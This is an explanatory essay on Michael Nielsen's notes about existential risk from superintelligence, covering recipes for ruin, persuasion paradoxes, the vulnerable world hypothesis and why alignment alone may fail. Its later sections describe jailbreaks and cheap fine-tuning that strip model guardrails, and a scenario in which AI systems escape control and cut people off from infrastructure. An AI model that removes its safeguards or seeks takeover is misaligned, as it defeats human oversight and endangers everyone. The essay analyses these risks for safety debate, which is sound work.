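# Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk from artificial superintelligence

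## The 2023 notes, their author and their main claims

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* is a long essay by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen. He published it on his website on 18 September 2023 and made small revisions ten days later. He concluded that AI systems far more capable than people could cause human extinction. He was more worried about what people would be able to do with such a system than about it escaping human control, which is the focus of most discussion. He therefore concluded that a system that does exactly what its makers intend could still help to cause the catastrophe, which is an awkward conclusion for AI safety research.

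### The author

Nielsen trained as a physicist. He worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1997 and 1998. In 2000 he and Isaac Chuang published what became the standard graduate textbook on the subject, according to Nielsen's *Projects timeline*. Between 2011 and 2015 he concentrated on AI and wrote a free online book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, credit the book with helping to bring them into the field.

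Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined further involvement. Fear of extinction was only one of his reasons, since at the time he thought the danger was some way off. His book barely mentions it, which struck him when he looked back in 2023. His doubts grew later. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a personal crisis in which he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking the book offline, but decided that these steps would be reflexes rather than the result of real investigation. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a research organisation whose motto is "The future, faster", and his home page lists existential risk first among his interests.

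### Terms

Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can quickly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks that people already do almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and places tasks with no agreed standard of "better", such as writing poetry, in a grey zone. The definition does not imply anything about how close today's language models are to ASI. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) adds that such a system would also have considerable capacity to act in the physical world.

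The term "existential risk" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and here it means a risk of human extinction. Nielsen uses it loosely, as he says in the 2025 essay. He includes catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, because these could lead to extinction by setting off wars or a collapse of infrastructure. This loose usage is a problem because evidence that a pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity is not evidence that one could kill everybody. Nielsen notes in 2023 that some people think complete extinction would be very hard to cause with either nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

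Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it controllable and have it do what its makers or users intend. Guardrails are the training and filters that stop a system from helping with requests judged harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes up throughout Nielsen's essays, is used for both. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT polite enough for general release.

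### An invented interview

The notes take the form of an interview, but Nielsen wrote the questions himself, distilling them from conversations with many people. He had struggled to write a conventional essay or paper because he thought those forms implied more confidence than most discussions of ASI deserve. He had set aside a few weeks for the subject but needed several months. Early in the notes, he warns that he doubts his arguments will change anyone's mind.

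Nielsen tells an imaginary interviewer that he believes in the risk. He has no strong feelings about its size, except that it is large enough to take very seriously. He expects ASI within three decades, and perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down interferes.

Nielsen declines to give a "probability of doom" because he thinks the outcome depends on what people choose. Humanity could make choices that render doom almost inevitable, even without ASI, or choices that make it extremely unlikely. He had grown tired of hearing people at AI companies quote their number fatalistically, as if their own work didn't affect it. He calls the phrase a "conceptual hazard", meaning an idea whose mere use leads to mistakes, and thinks it serves mainly as marketing.

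Nielsen's objection to putting a probability on catastrophe seems right about an unconditional number but less convincing about a conditional one. Anybody choosing between two policies needs some rough idea of how likely catastrophe is under each. Nielsen more or less grants this in a footnote, where he makes the same objection to forecasts of when ASI will arrive, then offers one (a few years to a few decades) on the condition that attitudes, policy and world peace hold roughly steady. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to governments, objects to such figures for a different reason, that they are speculation presented as numbers. Better evidence would answer that objection but not Nielsen's, because even a well-founded number can lull people into treating the outcome as settled.

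Nielsen argues that humanity can build ASI and probably will, fairly soon, and that ASI will greatly speed up science and technology. In his view, deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses (quantum mechanics underlies modern medicine and computing, but also nuclear weapons), so faster discovery will bring destructive powers along with beneficial ones and put them within reach of small groups. These powers may include a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, cheap way to end humanity or do world-changing damage. Guardrails will not keep such a recipe from people for long, since others can remove them or build systems without them. He concludes that aligning particular AI systems is not enough, and that it may bring the danger closer by making those systems better products.

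These risks don't depend on an ASI having aims of its own. Nielsen finds such a system quite plausible, but he points out that if a malevolent ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use it to do terrible damage.

### Three persuasion paradoxes

As a teenager, Nielsen found time dilation absurd, but the facts eventually forced him to accept it. Physicists as a group changed their minds in the same way, and remarkably quickly. He saw nothing like this in the dispute over ASI. People with relevant expertise disagreed enormously, rarely changed their minds about anything large, and seemed to pick their positions by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". At first he thought the work must be poor. Later he came to believe that good arguments are hard to make on this subject, for either side, and he gave three reasons, which he calls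 persuasion paradoxes.

The most direct way to show that something could kill everyone is to explain how, step by step, but instructions good enough to convince a sceptic are also good enough for someone to follow. Nielsen's example is a cheap antimatter bomb. Working plans for one would settle the argument but also begin the catastrophe, and even showing that antimatter is slightly easier to make than people had assumed would make the world more dangerous. So worried people stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things go bad. Nielsen understood the frustration but still thought it better to stay vague.

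Nielsen (2023) describes a real case in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. McPhee printed the remark, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman read it and worked out a design. Taylor had held back the method, but knowing that one existed was enough to start Zimmerman looking for it. The remaining obstacle to building a bomb was getting plutonium, which governments control.

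A second difficulty is that a convincing warning tends to prevent the predicted outcome by changing people's behaviour. Nielsen suggests that if someone in the early 1940s had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. He sees a weaker form of this effect in climate change, where fear of warming accounts for part of the rapid growth of renewable energy. He also anticipates the objection that it is inconsistent to claim that some arguments create the risk and others avert it. He replies that both can happen because what people do depends on what they understand.

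The remaining paradox is that any path to extinction people can describe in detail is one that did not take superhuman intelligence to find. Novelists face the same trouble when they write characters cleverer than themselves, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge spoke of "an opaque wall across the future". Some limits are predictable. An ASI will not break the laws of physics, and it probably will not find fast solutions to the hardest classes of computational problem. But people cannot foresee what it would actually do, and when Nielsen restated the paradoxes in December 2024, he singled this one out as the main barrier.

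A critic might give the paradox less weight, and Nielsen's own later work offers some support for this. ASI could matter a great deal without finding any new path to catastrophe. In the 2025 essay, Nielsen observes that work on engineered viruses or nuclear weapons now takes considerable expertise and resources, and that ASI would greatly reduce both requirements. If the need for skill is what protects us, then a path that experts can already describe is some evidence about the danger of ASI, and worried people can usefully say more than the paradox suggests.

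Nielsen thinks all three obstacles exist whether the fears are sound or "total baloney", and that they affect sceptics too. The lack of a concrete scenario would be a fair objection to warnings about meteor strikes or natural pandemics. But people worried about ASI have a good reason to keep their scenarios private, so the lack of published ones proves little. Sceptics also can't survey everything an ASI might think of and show that all of it is harmless. This may partly explain why Nielsen, as he remarks in a footnote, could find no book arguing that the risks of ASI are ordinary and manageable in as much depth as the books that argue the opposite. His own guess is simply that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a book.

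He has since faced the paradox of detail himself. His talk at Astera on 28 January 2026, which became *Which Future?*, had a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. He cut it from the text he published on 17 February. Nielsen writes that everything in the section was public knowledge, but that he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He knew that critics could now call the discussion too vague. The section was meant to give a second example of people stumbling on destructive powers they had not foreseen, and readers now have to take that example on trust.

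### Do the paradoxes put the case beyond refutation?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence, given its title, and is not. The three run an AI company and have an obvious interest in the matter, but their complaint deserves an answer, because a theory that explains in advance why nobody will see evidence for it should make anyone uneasy.

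The lack of a convincing published path to extinction is slight evidence against the risk. Nobody will ever publish a convincing path if none exists, but people who know of a real one will mostly keep quiet too, though perhaps not always. If, for illustration, a real path had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now, silence would have a probability of four in five if the path exists and would be certain if it doesn't. Somebody who started at even odds that a path exists should then lower their estimate to about 44 per cent. If only an ASI could find the path, silence is almost no evidence against the risk. In neither case is it evidence for the risk, and Nielsen does not say that it is.

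The point about self-defeating warnings is a weaker defense than it seems, because most such warnings are conditional. "If you build this, the atmosphere will burn" can be tested even if nobody builds it. Nielsen recounts that physicists checked that specific doomsday claim in 1946 without an explosion, by calculating that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the air. Experts can also check secret claims in private, although secrecy prevents everybody else from checking them.

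Ruling out one candidate recipe for ruin does not refute the general claim that some such recipe exists, because all the others remain. In December 2023, Nielsen concedes that the closely related Vulnerable World Hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. This is Bostrom's idea that some attainable technology would by default devastate civilization. Nielsen thinks that knowledge of fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can still make it more or less plausible. In 2025 he describes an exchange with an acquaintance who finds the hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his view. Nielsen writes that the obvious way to find out who is right is to wait until ASI arrives, but waiting is not much help with a decision that has to be made earlier.

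People can test the rest of the argument without a doomsday recipe. They can find out whether guardrails are easy to remove, whether AI speeds up research, and whether alignment work has helped to sell AI products. So the paradoxes make only one premise hard to test, though it is the most frightening one. They also fit Nielsen's 2023 view that the arguments on both sides were weak better than his 2026 view. He now calls the discovery of such recipes by ASI "very likely", though the same obstacles to showing it remain.

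### The later essays

Nielsen's own index, *xrisk*, lists ten pieces from August 2023 to February 2026. Five of them take the argument of the notes further.

- **December 2023:** *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* takes up Bostrom's hypothesis and asks whether surveillance could protect people without oppressing them.
- **January 2024:** Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, which he calls rough preliminary thinking, recasts alignment as a problem for a whole liberal society: how to put protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones and keep its values.
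- **December 2024:** *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* widens the worry from ASI to science and technology in general.
- **April 2025:** *ASI existential risk* argues that the central problem is the power ASI confers, whoever controls it; a postscript of 3 June says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hopes he is wrong.
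- **February 2026:** *Which Future?* shifts the main task to "external alignment", which means making the world outside an AI system safe.

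## Whether cheap recipes for catastrophe exist and whether AI would find them

### The oracle questions

Much of Nielsen's fear depends on whether there are recipes for ruin that nobody has found yet. In the 2023 notes he temporarily sets AI aside and asks whether an all-knowing oracle could give a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month an easy recipe for building a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. If not, he asks, what is the smallest sum that would be enough?

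Nielsen uses the oracle to separate the question of whether recipes for catastrophe exist from the question of whether an ASI could find them, which people usually argue about together. Discussions of ASI often credit the machine with godlike powers, and sceptics reasonably reply that no machine could have them. Because the oracle knows everything by stipulation, the first question depends only on what physics and today's technology allow. On the second, Nielsen grants that an ASI might be unable to find the recipes even if they exist, because the gap between human knowledge and complete knowledge is probably enormous.

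Nielsen questions the common intuition that destroying the world must take a vast amount of energy. He imagines shrinking the device, first to an arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons and then to a single electron. An electron with absurdly high energy seems like cheating, so he sets a low limit on the energy and turns to Ice-9, a form of water Kurt Vonnegut invented for the novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 stays solid at room temperature and makes any liquid water it touches freeze into more Ice-9, so one crystal dropped in the sea would freeze the oceans. Though fictional, the example answers the point about energy, because the crystal only rearranges water into another form with similar energy, and the process spreads by itself.

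Something a little like this happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when the air held only traces of oxygen and some cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that released it. The oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction. This was slow and nobody designed it, so it is little evidence of what teenagers with $10,000 could do, but it shows that something microscopic that copies itself can change a whole planet.

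Fire feeds itself, moves very fast and can char an area the size of a country, which would sound ludicrous to anyone who had never seen it. Nielsen thinks that with much more oxygen in the air, fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin, and that it isn't one mostly by luck. In December 2023 Nielsen added an invented planet with carbon dioxide for air and sands of magnesium grains under a thin protective crust. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. Magnesium, however, can burn in carbon dioxide, and an intense spark with a little oxygen might set the sands alight. The inhabitants would be safe only until they understood the chemistry, and until then they would have no reason to suspect danger. Nielsen made only basic checks of whether this would work.

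These examples show that our not having noticed such a recipe is weak evidence against its existence, though they aren't evidence that one exists on Earth. Nielsen also reports that quite a few scientists with a broad view of the history of technology find such recipes plausible. Their view is some evidence, though he conceded in December 2023 that people's intuitions here depend a good deal on their training.

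### Bostrom's broader hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

Bostrom's exact hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed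 them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's concept is much broader than a recipe for ruin. The technology need not be cheap, the harm can fall well short of extinction, and nobody has to intend it. His cases include a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, a version of global warming several times worse than the real one, and a physics experiment with a hidden danger.

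Of Bostrom's cases, only "easy nukes" resembles Nielsen's teenager. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would struggle to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Bostrom expects that even a government ban on nuclear physics would fail, because people shut out of the field would work out the secret themselves.

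Nielsen acknowledges in his June 2025 postscript that his version is more extreme than Bostrom's. It therefore needs more evidence. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. Someone could agree with that and still doubt that a teenager will ever be able to end the world for $10,000.

In *Which Future?* Nielsen drops the yes-or-no question and asks how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

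Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree is an improvement, because people can at least try to track how much money and how many people a given amount of destruction requires. But it makes the distinction in the oracle example less clear. A fire that would destroy a wooden city may do little harm in a concrete one, so whether something counts as a recipe for ruin depends on a society's defences as well as on physics. Nielsen had already noticed this in December 2023, after first assuming that it depended only on physics and the existing level of technology.

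### Four hopes

In 2023 Nielsen listed four hopes, any one of which would prevent ruin by this route. He strongly doubted all of them but gave no probabilities. The numbers below are guesses meant only to illustrate the argument's structure. Each is the chance that a hope fails, given that those above it have failed.

| Hope | Guessed chance of failure | What might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| No recipe exists | 0.3 | Defences that make a would-be recipe harmless |
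| ASI cannot find it | 0.5 | Limits on dangerous research |
| Guardrails keep it from people | 0.5 | Technical alignment |
| Nobody is both willing and able to use it | 0.5 | Policing and control of materials |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 3.75 per cent. Technical alignment acts mainly on the guardrails. Perfect guardrails would bring the total to zero, and useless ones would double it to 7.5 per cent. However, halving any of the other three numbers would cut the total by as much as halving the one for guardrails. The important question is which of the four people can lower, and for how long.

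The risk that guardrails fail grows with the number of developers, and the risk that someone uses a recipe for catastrophe grows with the number of people who have it. Guardrails must hold on every sufficiently capable system. If ten developers each had an independent 93 per cent chance of keeping theirs intact, the chance that at least one would fail is about 52 per cent. If ten million people had a recipe and each had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of using it, the chance that somebody would is about 63 per cent. Bostrom also argues that in a large enough population, a few people will do almost anything.

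Nielsen's example in 2025 is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. A recipe could also do great harm without anybody using it. In the 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines mass destruction becoming as easy as buying a gun in much of the United States. He expects governments to respond with surveillance and repression at least as bad as Stalin's, which he calls the optimistic scenario.

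The 0.5 for each of the last two hopes may be too low if many people have access to an ASI. The 0.3 for the existence of a recipe could be far too high, or too low, and nobody has a good way to tell.

### How far thought alone can go

Whether an ASI could find a recipe for catastrophe depends on how it would make discoveries. In 2023 Nielsen described three barriers to discovery. The first is intellectual, since some problems may be too hard even for an ASI, especially those where an answer is easy to check but very hard to find. The second is resources. Clever physicists, for example, still needed a huge and expensive accelerator to find the Higgs boson. The third is the need for experiments, which he examined most closely.

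Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still could not work out how human bodies function, because bodies depend on accidents of evolution. They might deduce that DNA is possible, but they would have to look at people to learn that human bodies use it. The same goes for the Earth's climate and for psychology. A cleverer scientist may need fewer observations in these fields, but would still need some.

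Thought alone can discover the most where people already have a very accurate theory, because they can derive facts from it that they would otherwise have to observe. Public-key cryptography, for example, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key, came from ideas about computation and needed no laboratory. Nielsen regards it as the discovery of a new phenomenon hidden in existing ideas. He expects ASI to find many more of these "emergent" phenomena, meaning behaviour that follows from known laws but is hard to guess from them. People have found such behaviour hard to derive. Physicists had studied water from first principles for two decades and, as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, still could not derive the standard equations of fluid flow from quantum mechanics.

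The boundary between thought and experiment is not sharp. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have thought its way to nuclear weapons. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the puzzle of what powered the sun was enough to suggest that very large explosions might be possible. That suspicion would still have been a long way from a design.

If Nielsen is right, AI should advance fastest in mathematics and the subjects built on it, and more slowly in fields where people have to handle living material. By late 2026 there was evidence about both kinds of field.

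### Evidence from 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. It overcame an intellectual barrier on one of the most famous problems in mathematics and required no experiments.

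Cryptography is closer to what Nielsen fears. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while trying out models it had not yet released, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

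This is good evidence for one part of Nielsen's argument, because a destructive possibility lay unnoticed in mathematics that the whole world relied on, and researchers came across it while testing AI models. It is much weaker evidence that recipes for ruin exist. Broken cryptography could do great damage, but it would fall far short of extinction, and in this case a replacement already exists. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the weaknesses are while the details stay secret.

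The best evidence from biology suggests otherwise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks, such as growing cells. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

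The models may have helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to finish, so they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason to be cautious about expert intuitions on this subject, including those Nielsen relies on.

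So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, and by December 2026 the models were more than a year old. On the other hand, participants got a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find.

A more fundamental limit is that the trial tested whether a chatbot can help beginners do things that experts already know how to do, not whether an ASI could discover something new. It bears mostly on the last of the four hopes, by showing that people with good instructions may still be unable to follow them. Nielsen would presumably reply that a recipe for ruin is easy to follow by definition, and that he expects an ASI to be able to act in the physical world. Both points are fair, but they also show how much his argument depends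 on the abilities of machines that nobody has built.

### Objections

A common argument against Ice-9 is that if it were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago and frozen the oceans. Nielsen thinks this is a good reason not to expect Ice-9 to appear by accident, but a poor reason to think nobody could design it. Chance amounts to a random search through an exponentially large number of possible arrangements of water molecules.

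A crude calculation shows how large the space of possible arrangements is. The oceans contain roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each had tried a new arrangement with its neighbours a trillion times a second for four billion years, that would make about 10⁷⁶ attempts. An arrangement that depended on 300 independent yes-or-no choices would be one of about 10⁹⁰ possibilities, so the chance that it had ever occurred would be roughly one in a hundred trillion. Somebody who understood water well would not have to search at random. The objection therefore works against very simple arrangements of things that nature mixes all the time, but not against devices like Bostrom's glass, metal and battery, which are simple to assemble yet would never form on their own.

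Nielsen uses the example of fire to respond to other people's feeling that immense destruction can't be cheap to cause. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions or even billions of dollars of damage. He cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses. The example refutes the general rule that harm is proportional to effort. It also shows that a society can keep a cheap danger under control, although protection cost about five times as much as the losses. Nielsen worries that something a few orders of magnitude worse than fire may exist, and we can't learn from fire whether it does.

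The objection from experiment is stronger, and Nielsen accepts much of it. One reader of the 2023 notes thought he had conceded too much. An ASI could direct a huge pool of robots, rank experiments by how much it would learn from each relative to its cost, run the best ones, update its models and repeat. The robots could also build more robots. This would turn much of the experimental barrier into a resource barrier. But cells would not grow any faster, and a laboratory on that scale would be expensive and hard to hide. A teenager therefore couldn't make the discovery, but a company or a government still might, and somebody else could then use it cheaply.

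In 2025 Nielsen wrote that the best sceptical reply is that institutions will adapt, as they did with the treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons. On this view, dangerous technologies will not arrive all at once, people will see smaller problems first, and ASI will help with the defence. Nielsen agrees that adaptation works well for most inventions, but thinks the reply assumes that capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can miss a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that defence can be much harder than attack.

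The cryptographic findings are a small test of this disagreement, and so far they favour the optimists. Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government before publishing, and moved their own switch to the newer standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could do so because the newer standards were ready before they were needed. A comparable discovery in a field without a ready replacement would be a harder test.

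### Loss of control as a case of too much power

In 2026 Nielsen calls loss of control to an ASI important but treats it as a special case of too much concentrated destructive power. In the 2025 essay he complains that people who find a machine takeover implausible often dismiss the whole risk, although the danger from humans having such power would remain.

Nielsen himself does not dismiss AI takeover. He expects companies to build systems with goals of their own because such systems will sell, and he points out that people have handed grave decisions to machines before. The Soviet Union designed its Dead Hand system to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if its leaders were killed.

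A reader of the 2025 essay objected that AI could displace humanity without any special technology, so nobody would need to discover a recipe for ruin. Robots much like today's could spread through the economy and take over more and more of the infrastructure, until the systems running the robots acted together to cut people off from what they need to live. Nielsen can answer that ASI is itself the dangerous technology, and in 2026 he calls it a kind of recipe for ruin. But he had admitted in the 2025 postscript that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, which makes it a poor fit for the term, even if it later becomes cheap.

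The scenario fits Bostrom's broader hypothesis much better. Many companies and governments would each gain by handing a little more work to machines, and together they would cause a disaster that none of them chose, as in his example of worse global warming. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat every danger from ASI as a cheap recipe, but it doesn't weaken the idea that the world is vulnerable.

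The four hopes, and the 3.75 per cent in the illustration, also leave out the danger of a machine takeover, because a takeover doesn't require any human to learn a recipe or want to use it. Whether AI systems stay under control matters far more for this danger than for misuse, so technical alignment is more valuable than its place in the table suggests. Nielsen is right that both dangers come from the power of the technology, but he also claims in his 2025 essay that whether ASI escapes control is not fundamental to how people should avert the risk. That is harder to accept, because keeping a recipe from a doomsday cult and keeping control of the machines that run the power grid are different tasks.

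## Why Nielsen doubts that aligning AI systems is enough

Nielsen accepts that technical alignment may work on a particular system. His objection is that one safe system does not stop anybody from building an unsafe one, and that a recipe for ruin gets out if a single system gives it away. He made the case in the 2023 notes and put it more strongly in 2025 and 2026. It has four premises and a conclusion:

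1. Taking guardrails off an AI system is easier than putting them on.
2. The ideas behind a safe ASI also let other people build unsafe ones.
3. The cost of building a system of any given ability keeps falling, and no scarce material stands in the way.
4. People disagree about what an aligned system should do, so some of them will want different guardrails or none.
5. Alignment therefore protects the world only if it holds for every ASI that anybody ever builds.

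### Removing guardrails

In 2023 Nielsen called the guardrails on ChatGPT and Claude "somewhat stable". People could still get those systems to do terrible things, but it took more work than with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users quickly got to repeat racial slurs in 2016. He was more worried about the elaborate schemes that safety researchers described to him for making an ASI safe. Nielsen compared such a scheme to a magic soup with 123 ingredients, which turns deadly if the cook gets the weight of any one wrong by more than 1 per cent. In his comparison, humanity eats only these soups, and they come from many different kitchens.

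If a cook got each of 123 ingredients right 99 times out of 100, all of them would be right only about 29 per cent of the time. The analogy suits a design in which every part has to work, but it is less apt for one with several independent safeguards, any of which is enough to prevent harm. Extra safeguards mostly protect against accidents, though, and don't help much if the person running the system wants to remove them all.

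There is good evidence that people can deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found in 2023 that undoing an open language model's safeguards cost only a few hundred dollars. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, were open to anyone. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and repair its guardrails, so the danger for closed systems comes more from theft or rivals than from tampering.

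Most guardrails train a model to withhold information it has learned. A more robust method is to filter the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material and anyone who wants it to must train it further. In 2026, Nielsen gave the example of Evo 2, a model of genomes from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Its developers trained it on sequences from roughly 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the finished model treated real human viruses as biologically implausible and did extremely badly when people prompted it to produce one.

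Nielsen still thinks it "nearly certain" that further training could undo the filter quickly and easily, and he writes that filtering "isn't a serious approach to safety." He adds that companies working on gene therapy have a strong commercial reason to try removing the filter, and nobody can stop them, because the developers released both the model and its training code.

Nielsen's verdict is stronger than his evidence supports. The developers of Evo 2 warn only that further training "may circumvent" the filter, and Nielsen cites no test of how much data, money or skill that would take, which determines who could do it. If undoing a filter took a well-equipped laboratory a year, the filter would stop most small groups, though not most states. Filtering looks less promising for an ASI, which by Nielsen's definition learns quickly and might work out the missing biology from what it already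 knows.

### How unsafe systems follow from safe ones

Nielsen imagines that the first ASIs come from a company he calls OpenAnthropicDeepSafetyBlobCorp and that they are completely safe. He argues that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, so other people will learn how the company did it and build their own, with less care or with a different notion of safety. If Nielsen knew how to build an ASI, Vladimir Putin could build one too, and would probably choose very different guardrails. In 2025 he added that people can easily repurpose alignment techniques to build less safe models, which makes those models cheaper.

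Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium, but Nielsen sees nothing comparable in AI. A system that takes massive resources today, he writes, "can be built for tuppence tomorrow". His example in 2023 was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Building it had taken a large team and a lot of money only a few years earlier, but small open-source groups were by then getting better results on modest budgets.

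Events since then mostly support him. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are some months behind the leading companies' models, and businesses use them widely. This is strong evidence that access to capable AI spreads fast, but weaker evidence that small groups can build such systems themselves, because the best open-weight models still come from developers with large budgets. If those developers stopped publishing their weights, everyone who relies on these models would fall further behind.

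Computing hardware is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, since governments can count advanced chips and restrict their sale. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, whereas better ideas keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. If, for illustration, the first ASI cost $10 billion and the price fell by two-thirds every year, an equally capable system would cost about $41 million after five years and about $170,000 after ten. In this example, chip controls could keep ASI in a few hands for several years but not permanently. Nielsen is right that the parallel with nuclear weapons fails in the long run, but those years could be very valuable if people used them to prepare.

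### Aligned with whom?

In a footnote to the notes, Nielsen calls perfect alignment an incoherent concept, because being aligned with Putin is not the same as being aligned with your friendly neighbour. By 2025 he was also arguing that disagreement over whose values to follow makes aligned systems harder to build. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, since answers can be checked against nature. An aligned system also needs guardrails, and where they go depends on a social consensus that is hard to reach and keeps shifting. Nielsen concludes that it is "intrinsically far easier to build unrestricted systems than aligned ones".

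Some people already want different limits on what AI systems reveal. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. Nielsen doubts that armed forces will accept a model that withholds dangerous truths from them, and he expects many open-source groups to object as well. In 2025 he observed that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, appeared to have few or no guardrails on dangerous biology.

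People disagree much less about the worst cases, however. Governments that disagree about what a chatbot may say about politics could still agree that it must not help a cult kill a billion people. But the knowledge needed to cause such harm also has good uses. Nielsen points out that gene therapy needs viruses that can infect people and evade the immune system, so a ban on learning how such viruses work would also hold back medicine.

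Nielsen also treats two parts of technical alignment as equally unstable: making a system obey the people who run it, and making it refuse harmful requests. Many people have a motive to remove the refusals, but almost everyone, including Putin, would want their own ASI to obey them. Disagreement about values is therefore a much stronger reason to expect misuse than to expect a machine takeover.

In a comment on the 2023 notes, Sharmake Farah, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Noosphere89, argued that when someone "jailbreaks" a model, meaning that they get it to ignore its guardrails, the model still obeys someone, but now it is the jailbreaker instead of the company. Farah took this as good news, because it suggests that language models are easier to control than pessimists feared. But he accepted that progress on alignment would then increase the risk of misuse, which is close to Nielsen's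 own view. The good news is limited, because a chatbot that answers one request at a time has little chance to pursue its own aims, while an ASI running a long project would have many chances.

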